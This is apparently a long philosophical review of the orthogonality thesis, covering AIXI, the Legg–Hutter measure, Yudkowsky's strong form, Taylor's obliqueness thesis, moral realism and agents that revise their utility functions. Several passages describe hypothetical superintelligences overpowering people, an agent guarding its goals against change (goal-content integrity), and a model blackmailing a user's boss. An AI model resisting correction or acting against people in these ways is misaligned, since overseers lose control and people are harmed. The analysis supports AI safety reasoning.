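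The wheeled robot whose goal is to survey reefs also needn't be stupid. It scores 0.1 because it has wheels, and no plan could do better. If intelligence is skill in choosing means to ends, this robot is as intelligent as the one that delivers parcels, just as a chess master who starts without a queen may play brilliantly and lose.

Bennett seems to have hesitated over how much he was refuting. His first version, posted on 19 March 2025, defines the "strong orthogonality thesis" as the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The second, posted the next day, drops the word "strong" but argues in the same steps. The argument does count against the view that an agent's goal has no bearing on how well it will perform with a given body. Dropping "strong" doesn't make it count against the claim that every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible.

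### Intelligence on no particular body

Bennett can reasonably reply that the thesis allows any *level* of intelligence to go with any goal, and that someone had to decide how to assign the scores of 0.9 in the table. If a policy of doing nothing can score near the top on a suitable machine, then calling an agent highly intelligent means very little unless one specifies the machine.

Leike and Hutter strengthen this answer by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If another policy does better somewhere by acting differently, one can write an environment that gives full reward for the original policy's choice and none for the other's. So no agent outranks another on every reference machine, because a tester can always choose a machine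 that puts enough weight on such an environment.

The mathematical version of the thesis holds relative to every reference machine, even though there is no absolute scale on which to state it. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet within any one frame a car can go north as fast as another goes south. On any fixed reference machine, there is an AIXI-like planner for each continuous utility function, and these planners differ only in their goals. A different machine would give all of them different beliefs, perhaps foolish ones, but every goal would still have a planner.

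The loss of an absolute scale is a bigger problem for the argument that superintelligence is possible, which assumes that humans fall well short of the maximum score. If a person's behaviour is computable, there is some reference machine on which that person scores within ε of the maximum, and on that scale nothing could be much more intelligent. Nobody would choose such a machine, because it ignores almost everything people regard as intelligent, but this judgement comes from outside the mathematics of Υ. Legg's comparison of brains with computer chips is unaffected, because it doesn't use the scale.

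### Weakness instead of simplicity

Bennett proposes to replace simplicity with what he calls weakness. *The Wrong Razor* defines the weakness of a correct policy as the number of further commitments compatible with it. On this view, an agent should prefer the weakest correct policy, which leaves the most options open, over the one with the shortest description.

Suppose two policies meet every current requirement, and ten others might arise. Policy P is compatible with eight of them and policy Q with three. If one new requirement arrives and all ten are equally likely, P has an 80 per cent chance of still being correct and Q has 30 per cent. Rewriting the policies in another programming language would change their lengths but not these chances. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest correct policy, here P, is the best strategy when the unseen requirements are "exchangeable", roughly meaning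 that none is more likely than another. He reports that in experiments for his thesis, this method generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of a preference for simplicity.

The condition matters. If Q can handle the two requirements that P cannot, and those two arise nine times out of ten, Q is the better choice even though it is much less weak. Anyone who ranks agents by weakness still has to assume something about which requirements will arise, as the designer of a reference machine does.

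Bennett published parts of the theory at conferences on artificial general intelligence, and his examiners accepted the thesis without changes. But the paper on orthogonality is a preprint, and he deposited *The Wrong Razor* himself on Zenodo, an open repository, where it is labelled a "conference paper".

If Bennett's replacement succeeds, it will weaken his case against the orthogonality thesis. He wants a standard that gives objective limits on intelligence, and *The Wrong Razor* describes one ideal agent for a fixed body and another that applies across bodies. An objective standard would restore the levels of intelligence that his criticism of AIXI removes. It would also not determine an agent's goals, since a policy is correct only for a given task, and an agent could choose the weakest correct policy for counting sand as well as for curing a disease.

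## Do agents with limited computation pay more for some goals?

Yudkowsky defends a stronger claim than Bostrom or Armstrong do in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The weak form of the thesis is that arbitrarily intelligent agents could exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that pursuing a goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself.

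Yudkowsky gives the example of an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that produce more. They would also remember to grow food and eat it. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so he sees no reason why it should be more complicated or less efficient than people who make them for the money. The strong claim would be false if, for example, such an agent needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it a worse planner.

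The revision history on the Alignment Forum shows that in an earlier version, the claim was that *creating* such an agent involves no extra difficulty. The later version is only about the agent's existence, so it wouldn't count against the claim if engineers found a goal very hard to instil.

The AIXI construction supports the weak form for goals over histories but can't support the strong form, because it gives every planner unlimited computation. Υ likewise doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Two goals can therefore have equally good ideal planners even if one is a thousand times harder for a real machine to pursue.

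Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows of a reason why practical planners should exist for some goals, such as worthwhile happiness, but not for making paperclips. But the designs he cites were far from practical. In early 2017, the latest designs for agents that reason about their own successors needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of n symbols, a ten-symbol statement takes more than 10^308 steps.

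### What a planning budget buys

Suppose two agents can each use 1,000,000 computing steps before acting. Each draws plans at random, evaluates them one at a time and carries out the best. One wants paperclips and needs 10 steps to evaluate a plan, so it can compare 100,000 plans. The other wants a stable climate and has to simulate the weather, which takes 10,000 steps per plan, so it can compare only 100.

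If an agent compares n random plans, the best one beats, on average, this share of all possible plans:

n/(n + 1)

The paperclip agent's best plan should therefore lie near the 99.999th percentile, meaning that about one plan in 100,000 would be better. The climate agent's best plan should lie near the 99th percentile, so about one in 100 would be better. The climate agent would need a billion steps to match the paperclip agent.

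How much this matters depends on how good the very best plans are. If the top 1 per cent of climate plans all work about equally well, the smaller search loses almost nothing, but if only one plan in 50,000 would solve the whole problem, the climate agent will almost certainly miss it. The agent might also save effort by testing plans roughly first. If a 10-step estimate is fairly reliable, it can screen 50,000 plans in 500,000 steps and use the other 500,000 to evaluate the best 50 fully.

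So agents with limited computation do need more of it for some goals, but Yudkowsky's strong claim already allows for this. A planner who wanted only money, and was paid to stabilise the climate, would also need 10,000 steps per plan. His extreme example is an agent that wants a SHA-512 hash of the state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. There is no known practical way to work back from a desired hash to the data that would produce it, so no payment would help anyone find a good plan.

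It would be different if only the agent with the goal needed extra computation. Suppose the climate agent had to use another 10,000 steps per plan to make sure it would keep caring about the climate, while the paid planner did not. The climate agent could then compare only 50 plans, and the best of them would lie near the 98th percentile. Yudkowsky counts such difficulties, along with any special difficulty in designing a successor with the same goal, as evidence against his claim; excluding them would make the claim true by definition.

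Armstrong's restricted thesis excludes goals that are too hard to describe or check. If checking a plan against a goal took all 1,000,000 steps, the agent could evaluate only one plan, chosen at random, which on average would lie at the 50th percentile. Armstrong could exclude this goal, while Yudkowsky could include it and attribute the agent's poor performance to the goal's difficulty. Neither would have to say that a cleverer agent with the same number of steps could do much better.

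### How large a loss would matter?

In comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis. Yudkowsky explained that he would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think, say, 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano had assumed that the efficiency must approach 100 per cent as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99 per cent confidence was much too high even if the paperclip maximiser had to be only half as efficient as other agents.

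He suggested several ways in which some goals might take more resources to pursue. A large agent may contain many internal processes, some of which promote their own spread instead of the agent's goal. An agent that cared about something specific would have to keep suppressing those processes, while one that only wanted to expand its influence could let them compete. Useful algorithms might also be naturally suited to goals about sensory signals, so an agent with a goal about the world would have to use a constant share of its resources to redirect them.

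Complicated goals could also hinder an agent in another way, because it has to use its goal in small decisions as well as large ones. A company whose aim fits on a postcard can give every employee a copy, but if the aim fills a library, employees must either keep consulting it or act without knowing much of it.

Christiano also estimated how a small loss of productivity might affect a race between two AI projects. If luck typically changed each project's productivity by a factor of two, a project that was 5 per cent less productive would still have about a 48 per cent chance of winning. The handicap would matter more against many competitors or in a long race, where luck tends to even out. He called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He offered these as possibilities, and they mostly concern whether a capable agent can have a given goal with little loss of productivity. He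 also gave some probability to the idea that only certain goals could remain stable in powerful agents with limited computation, and thought that human values were more likely to be excluded than the goal of making paperclips.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same values. She calls something orthogonal if it is basically independent of intelligence, and diagonal if it converges to a single point as intelligence increases. She takes the idea of a diagonal from the philosopher Nick Land. She thinks agents also have oblique parts, which change with intelligence but may end up in different places, and that nobody can neatly separate these parts into fixed values and converging beliefs.

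She reads Yudkowsky's strong claim as implying a simple sum. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, and with c for a constant, it is

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c

The sum fails if a goal can reuse parts of the agent's machinery. Suppose the machinery takes 1,000 bits to describe and each of two goals takes 100 bits by itself. If the machinery already contains 60 bits of one goal's description, an agent with that goal takes about 1,040 bits and an agent with the other goal takes about 1,100, leaving out c. If agents were weighted by description length the way Υ weights environments, the shorter one would be 2^60 times as likely. But both agents are possible, so this example only shows how natural or likely a pairing is.

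Taylor mainly objects that arguments from ideal agents assume very high intelligence from the start. Ideal agents have exact probabilities and a consistent utility function, which no limited agent can compute in a complicated world. A less intelligent agent may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If it will pay a cent for each swap it prefers, a trader can sell it three swaps that leave it with its original drink and three cents less. Taylor expects agents to develop more consistent preferences, and so change their values, as they become more intelligent, partly because inconsistent preferences can be exploited like this.

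This is a good reason to doubt that a highly intelligent agent could keep circular preferences. But the trader can't exploit someone who consistently prefers tea, or someone who consistently prefers juice. Pressure towards consistency restricts the form of an agent's goals, but it need not favour human welfare over paperclips.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. Suppose an agent gives rain and sunshine a probability of one half each. If its probability of rain rises to two thirds and the value of every outcome in the rain halves, the expected value of every action falls by a third, so the agent makes the same choices. Since intelligence affects beliefs, Taylor thinks it unlikely that values are independent of intelligence. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, because some beliefs might be as fixed as values.

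To show how beliefs can change without converging, she uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The probabilities are prices in a betting market among computer programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. The longer the market runs, the more consistent its prices become. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so bets on them never settle, and their prices can approach different limits. But these prices still change as they do so. If a designer used symbols in this system to represent what an agent values, the agent's judgements about them would tend to change in the same way.

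A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's concession already covers this. If the best way to achieve a goal depends on a statement that nobody can prove or disprove, then the goal itself is hard, even for someone who pursues it only for pay. The reply works when the agent is unsure how to achieve its goal, but less well when it is unsure what the goal refers to.

Taylor thinks this second kind of uncertainty is common, because people state goals using concepts that later knowledge may overturn. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and then learns to hold sheets together with static electricity. It has to decide whether a charged patch counts as a paperclip, and its old concept may not settle this. Two agents that had always agreed about paperclips could now disagree. Taylor compares such changes to finding that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected differently, so the old plan fits only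 if it is distorted. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate old values into new concepts, but says she would change her mind if somebody found one.

She makes the same point about Yudkowsky's alien. As people became more intelligent, they would revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would accept as a paperclip, so the paid planner's aims would shift too. This weakens the example as evidence that goals stay fixed, but it also suggests that the planner who wants paperclips for their own sake is at no special disadvantage.

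Taylor rejects the strong claim and doubts the weak one, because very inconsistent values may limit an agent's intelligence. But in the comments on her post, she allows that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent, so she mainly argues that pairings of goals and intelligence are often unnatural or unstable. One commenter argued that for any consistent goal defined in concepts that fit reality, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal. Taylor's arguments don't rule this out. She guesses that values and intelligence are about three degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, while the commenter suspects 60. Taylor admits that it is unclear what question she is answering with her number.

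She also points out that animals unable to do mathematics won't value elegant proofs as mathematicians do. A commenter on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* similarly observes that some goals do not fit into very simple models of the world, and concludes that this kills the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead". That conclusion is too strong, because the observation rules out sophisticated goals in simple agents, which Bostrom already listed as exceptions, but does not rule out any goal in highly intelligent agents.

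### One agent for every goal

Beren's blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* looks at the resources needed to build an agent with a replaceable goal. Such an agent has a separate world model, planner and reward function, so the model and planner continue to work if an engineer changes the reward function. Many trained systems instead learn directly which actions earn a particular reward. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* compares the first approach to AIXI and calls the second "amortised" because training does much of the computation for later decisions in advance.

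Suppose a delivery robot needs 10,000 steps of computation to plan each trip. A second robot trains for 1,000,000 steps and then chooses each trip in one step. After about 100 trips, the trained robot has used less computation than the planner, and the gap keeps growing. But if the goal changes every 50 trips and the trained robot has to train again each time, it uses about twice as much computation as the planner.

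Specialising also saves memory. The trained robot can ignore everything that doesn't affect its deliveries, while an agent that must be ready for any goal also has to learn facts it would need only for other goals. Beren concludes that there is a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that efficient systems will often give up some flexibility. The balance differs between tasks, since learning by trial and error can itself take a lot of computation, and the strongest Go programs combine training with search.

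A commenter objected that this argument swaps the order of the quantifiers. The thesis requires only that some agent could exist for each goal, while Beren discusses a single agent that could pursue all of them. Beren distinguishes orthogonality in design from an agent's ability to switch goals while running, and says his argument is only about the second. After other readers complained, he agreed that he needed a better name for it.

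Beren's argument therefore doesn't count against the existence of any pairing of capability and goal, or even show that a pairing takes a lot of computation. A specialised paperclip maker may need no more computation than a specialised pin maker, but one machine that can become either needs a lot. This weakens the AIXI construction as a model of real agents, because the construction keeps the same predictor and planner for every goal.

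### Goals that refer to the agent

Armstrong excluded goals that refer to an agent's own intelligence. One critic argues that this small exception covers every goal about the physical world. A powerful agent is an important part of that world, so its model of the world must include itself. If its planner can get a better score by corrupting the model, it will do so unless the goal includes keeping the model intact. On this view, a highly intelligent agent can't have a goal about the world unless that goal also protects the agent's own machinery.

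Several readers replied that an agent doesn't need a separate goal of keeping its model accurate, because an agent that wants paperclips already has that as an instrumental goal. The agent uses its current model to judge any plan to corrupt that model, so it rejects the plan for the same reason that Hibbard's agent leaves the paperclip sensor alone. An agent that tampers with a counter to raise its reading has a goal about the counter, and a highly intelligent agent can have that goal too.

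The critic also worried that the part of the agent that improves the model might manipulate the planner, by showing it false dangers, to make the world easier to predict. Readers answered that this treats one component as a second agent with its own plans. Designers could build an agent with this flaw, but they don't have to.

These replies answer the claim that the pairings are impossible. Protecting the model of the world will still use resources, but people who make paperclips for money also need an accurate model. This would count against Yudkowsky's strong claim only if agents that want paperclips for their own sake needed more resources to protect theirs.

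### Values as a filter

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which argues that evolved intelligence is inherently full of values, makes a more ambitious objection based on how many things an agent could think about. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. No agent can examine them all, so it needs some way to see at once what is relevant. Values let animals do this. An animal notices a smell of rot or the crack of a twig without first considering everything else in the forest.

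The paper concludes that an agent with a single rigid goal would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. For physical agents, this comes close to denying that some pairings of capability and goal can exist. But the numbers show only that an agent can't check every option. Deep Blue beat the world champion without examining 10^88 sequences, using rules of thumb that served no purpose except winning at chess. An agent that wanted paperclips would need rules about what matters for making paperclips, and might have to learn a great many of them. The paper gives no reason why those rules must include concern for anything else.

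The paper also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, because they learn human values and knowledge from the same texts. It puts the chance that such a model would suggest human flesh as a raw material for paperclips at zero. But elsewhere it warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and recommends safeguards against this. If models can take harmful steps towards an ordinary goal, learning from human texts does not guarantee that they share human values.

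A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests a more modest view, that these models can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, judging by their training data. These would include a blackmailer's goals as well as a nurse's. Learning from human texts may well make some goals much more likely than others in today's models, but that isn't evidence that an intelligent agent with a different history couldn't have the others. Similarly, Bennett's argument from embodiment showed that one body suits a goal badly, which didn't rule out the goal.

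*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that unusual pairings of capability and goals are logically possible, and examines which ones would survive competition. It argues that agents that value intelligence itself, keep their options open and improve their model of the world have an advantage over agents with other goals. Yudkowsky answers part of this by arguing that a paperclip maximiser that understands how useful science is will do science, so it need not lose to a more curious rival.

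Working this out each time might still take some computation, which could slow an agent's growth. If agents that want paperclips multiplied by 1 per cent less each generation than agents that value intelligence, then starting from equal numbers, they would have about 37 per cent as many descendants after 100 generations. A handicap of that size could make paperclip maximisers rare among competing agents, but it wouldn't affect an agent without competitors in this way.

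## Would greater intelligence change an agent's goals?

Υ takes the rewards in each environment as given, so it doesn't assess an agent's choice of goal. Yet people often treat choosing goals as part of intelligence. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives the example of an adult playing chess with a small child. The adult might let the child win, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. If the environment rewards only checkmate, letting the child win lowers the adult's score.

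Υ can give credit for thinking about goals, as long as the tester already has the answers. An environment could describe two ways of life and reward the agent for choosing the one that a panel of philosophers prefers. A highly intelligent agent would learn to answer well, but it would do so for the sake of the reward. Its score wouldn't depend on whether it adopted the better way of life itself, so if doing that is part of intelligence, Υ doesn't measure it.

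### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think this gap spoils the usual argument for fearing superintelligent machines, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity.

They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which covers everything the human mind can do, including reflecting on goals. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They count the Legg–Hutter definition and AIXI as instrumental. If the meaning does change, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't show that no feathers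 are dark.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises, and they test each of the two meanings. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could question that goal and give it up, so a mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do the same.

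If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Go programs already play better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous one would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could widen its view like the general wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go matters.

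### Can one meaning serve both premises?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a human can, but it need not accept them all. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning, "better" means "more wins". The claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is then false, because both choices lead to the same number of wins.

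One could object that this builds the machine's goal into the meaning of "better". Häggström therefore also tries definitions that don't mention the goal. One such definition calls an act bad if it breaks the Ten Commandments. The machine could work out that killing everyone would be bad in this sense, and it would still have no reason to care.

A machine reflecting on its final goal would judge any alternative by that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so in most situations it would keep its present goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't appeal to a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that could do so was never a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something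 worthier. He admits that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he is defending.

His main reply still holds, because the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary separates predictions from standards. "I can't win if someone switches me off" is a prediction, and a planner needs predictions like it for almost any goal. "Some things matter more than winning" is a standard, and it doesn't help the planner win. Even the general who gives up a battle to win the war doesn't need to ask whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, a machine can keep widening its search for means indefinitely without needing a new standard for choosing ends.

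An instrumental notion of intelligence can therefore be used in both premises, but only if it is Legg and Hutter's informal definition rather than Υ. The first premise requires a machine that can achieve goals in many environments, including ones where people try to stop it. The second requires that a machine could have this ability whatever its goal. A superb planner with no interest in reward can get a poor Υ score, so if "superintelligent" meant "has a very high Υ", the second premise would be false for many goals.

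Even after settling on one meaning, showing that a harmful goal is possible does not show that it is likely. Häggström thinks the argument shows only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero. His own estimate for the next hundred years is somewhere near 10 per cent, but he bases it on a book-length argument, not on these two premises.

### If there are moral truths

Häggström's reply would fail if there were a standard that every sufficiently intelligent agent had to adopt. Morality might be such a standard, if three claims are true:

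1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which things these are.
3. Anyone who judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

A superintelligent agent would then know what is right and be moved to do it. If this motive were strong enough, the agent would stop turning people into paperclips.

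*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) shows that these claims are respectable. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

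In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues that a superintelligence would probably discover moral truths if there are any. A machine that reasons well in general would reason well about biology, so a brilliant machine that is wrong only about evolution is unlikely, though possible. It would also learn mathematics, even though numbers can't be observed. If there are moral truths too, it would be strange for the machine to miss only those. One reader replied that false views about logic or mathematics may eventually lead to contradictions, while false moral views don't seem to. If so, careful reasoning might make an agent's moral views more consistent without making them true.

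According to Dung, Peter Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that people's moral learning and their other learning depend on each other. If the same is true of machines, those that become superintelligent will usually become moral too, though an immoral superintelligence remains possible.

Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) starts from a practical difficulty in giving a machine any complicated goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips with no paper left to hold and nobody left to use them. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a paperclip maximiser is much less threatening. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out for itself what its final goal is, which Petersen argues amounts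 to reasoning about final goals.

Hume's view of motivation seems to make it impossible for a machine to reason about its final goal. If the machine changes the goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that the machine look for the version of its goal that best coheres with its beliefs and other aims. Coherence can guide this reasoning without being a goal itself. He concedes that coherence may not be enough to make the machine ethical, because a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. But he argues that any superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, combined with coherent reasoning, would lead it to behave ethically.

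This is a good reason to expect that a machine with a vague goal would refine it, as Taylor's agents must when new knowledge overturns their old concepts. It is a weaker reason to expect the refined goal to be ethical. A machine can coherently decide either that staples count or that they don't, and neither decision makes it care about people. The argument is also weak for goals simple enough to program directly, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible.

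### Intelligence without full rationality

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not be fully rational, so it might not be moved by moral facts even if the realist is right that any fully rational agent would understand them and be moved by them. Just as Parfit's man could plan superbly despite his indifference to future Tuesdays, a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts fully. For predicting what the machine will do, its ability to plan matters more than whether it counts as rational.

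Petersen thinks the Tuesday example works against Bostrom, and uses a story from the philosopher Sharon Street to explain why. Hortense, who has the same indifference, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel on the day, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. The plan has to work even though she will know every detail of it on Tuesday. It might be less trouble to pay for the anaesthetic, as anyone else would.

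Petersen concludes that Hortense changes her final goals twice a week, and that Bostrom's own account of planning makes this a defect. He is right that she is a poor example of an impeccable planner. But a paperclip maximiser's final goal stays the same, so it never has to plan around a later change in its own goals.

The realist's third claim is also less helpful than it looks. Dung asks us to consider people, such as a professor of ethics, who understand moral theory very well but have no inclination to act on it. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They would say the same of a machine that wrote "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine. Many internalists also hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only agents who are,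 for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

A realist could answer that this machine lacks some moral knowledge, and so isn't superior to people in every domain. That may be true, but it would matter to the machine's victims only if the missing knowledge made it worse at predicting, deceiving or overpowering people. Railton's argument is more promising than the one from internalism because his evidence about learning could show that it has this effect, which the meaning of "moral judgement" can't.

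Even if moral truth motivated every superintelligence, humanity might not survive. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if only the total amount of pleasure mattered. A machine acting on this truth would have reason to turn all matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from ideal for this. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for people and letting the machine convert the rest of the accessible universe.

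### Designers who want a goal to last

As machines become more intelligent, their goals might also become more similar for reasons other than moral truth. Armstrong considers the claim, which he calls convergence, that all superintelligent machines designed by people would end up with one of a small set of goals, whatever the cause. His main objection is that this would have to happen despite determined resistance.

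Suppose a company wants a machine that makes paperclips, but suspects that very intelligent machines tend to become charitable. It will try to build a machine that doesn't care about charity, test it for signs of charity, and start again if it finds any. A machine that improves itself has the same reason to prevent charity, because a charitable successor would make fewer paperclips. For convergence to hold, all these efforts must fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers know exactly what they are trying to prevent. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

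Designers may well fail, but Armstrong asks why their failures should lead to the same few goals rather than a wider variety. Suppose a machine redesigns itself ten times, with a 10 per cent chance each time of changing its goal by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, so the machine will probably lose its original goal. But a hundred machines that made such mistakes at random would end up with many different goals. Their goals would converge only if something biased the mistakes towards the same goals.

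The argument is less effective against the weaker claim that no superintelligence designed by people could have goals from certain large categories. Armstrong calls this claim incompleteness, and he accepts that designers may have no way to give a machine the goal they want it to have. If true, incompleteness would refute the thesis as it applies to machines that people could build.

Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves whenever the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if moral truth moves every intelligent agent. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, just as rain that falls on a mountain range collects in one of several lakes. Designers would then have to find out which resting places are safe and give the machine an initial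 goal that leads to one of them.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

The self-improving machine in Armstrong's argument has a motive that Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that wants paperclips now will probably get more of them if it still wants them next year, so it has reason to prevent changes to its final goal. It needs no other reason to keep the goal. Bostrom considers this motive even more basic than survival for software agents, because an agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy as long as the others share its goal.

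The earlier construction, which gave AIXI a replaceable goal, shows how this works. Let π₁ be the best policy for an agent's present goal, u₁, and let π₂ be the best policy for some other goal, u₂. Write V₁ for expected value as measured by the present goal. By definition, no policy does better than π₁ on this measure, so

V₁(ξ,π₁) ≥ V₁(ξ,π₂)

Judged by its current goal, the agent can't gain by switching to π₂. But this assumes that the mixture of environments, ξ, stays the same after the switch. If others can see the agent's goal and treat it accordingly, changing the goal also changes the agent's environment, and the agent may gain from the switch.

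Two of Bostrom's four exceptions are of this kind. An agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its agreements so that others will trust it enough to make agreements with it. If others like or dislike some of its goals, the agent might also change those goals to please or frustrate them.

The other two exceptions can arise without other agents. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Or storing part of its goal might use more resources than that part is worth. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a detailed rule for valuing clips on the moons of Neptune, and storing the rule uses resources that could make one clip. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the rule will ever matter, and 100 clips would then be at stake, keeping it gains only 0.1 of a clip on average, so the agent should delete it.

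People seem to give up their goals more easily than this. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already value becoming someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes gaining the new goal. He also notes that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, so what looks like a change of goal may be the discovery of one they already had.

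### An agent that gains by changing

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, develops the exception about trust. A machine that wants paperclips needs Alice's help and promises her a reward. Suppose her help would let it make 100 clips, and giving her the reward would reduce that by 30. Once she has helped, the machine would do better to break its promise and keep all 100. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the machine makes none of them.

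Now suppose the machine can change its utility function where Alice can see, so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 50 clips. Cheating her would then be worth 100 − 50 = 50, and paying her would be worth 70, so it will pay. Alice can rely on this, so she helps, and the machine makes 70 clips, which is a better result by its old goal than it would have got by keeping that goal.

A machine that changes its goal for this kind of reason usually expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. A more intelligent machine is more likely to notice when such a change would help, so the goal it ends up with depends on its intelligence.

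Competition could take this further. The three authors imagine many machines with the same technology competing for resources they need to survive, where falling slightly behind is fatal. A machine that gives a little more weight to loyalty will attract better allies, so its rivals have to do the same. Unless they agree on a limit, the survivors will give nearly all their weight to influencing one another and very little to making paperclips. They might even end up with almost the same utility function, without any moral truth causing their goals to converge. That shared function could favor taking revenge even when it harms the avenger, since this deters attackers.

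An agent that compromises on its goals can also end up losing them completely. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A third machine, whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks, both will agree, and the former paperclip maximiser will end up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change only on the condition that any later change also be an improvement by its original goal, but that condition might make its allies trust it less.

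These examples refute the claim that orthogonality holds in every environment. If Alice can see its goals, a highly intelligent machine that cares only about paperclips has good reason to change them. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström also describe an environment where such a machine can keep its goal, because it is far more powerful than everyone else and doesn't have to worry about how they treat it. The weaker thesis is therefore not refuted. Even in Alice's world, the machine is an intelligent paperclip maximiser when it decides to change. This is enough for Armstrong's thesis, which doesn't cover how agents develop.

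### Arguing about agents or about a word

A hypothetical machine predicts, plans and persuades better than any group of people, and uses these abilities to cover the planet in paperclips. A critic may refuse to call it intelligent because it never questions its goal. If the critic agrees that such a machine could exist, the disagreement is only about the word "intelligent".

To really disagree, the critic must deny that the machine is possible. Dung explains that the critic would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have, or to learn, some problem-solving ability. Perhaps nobody can negotiate well without caring about fairness for its own sake, for example. Successful con artists make this hard to believe, but it is at least a claim about what agents can do.

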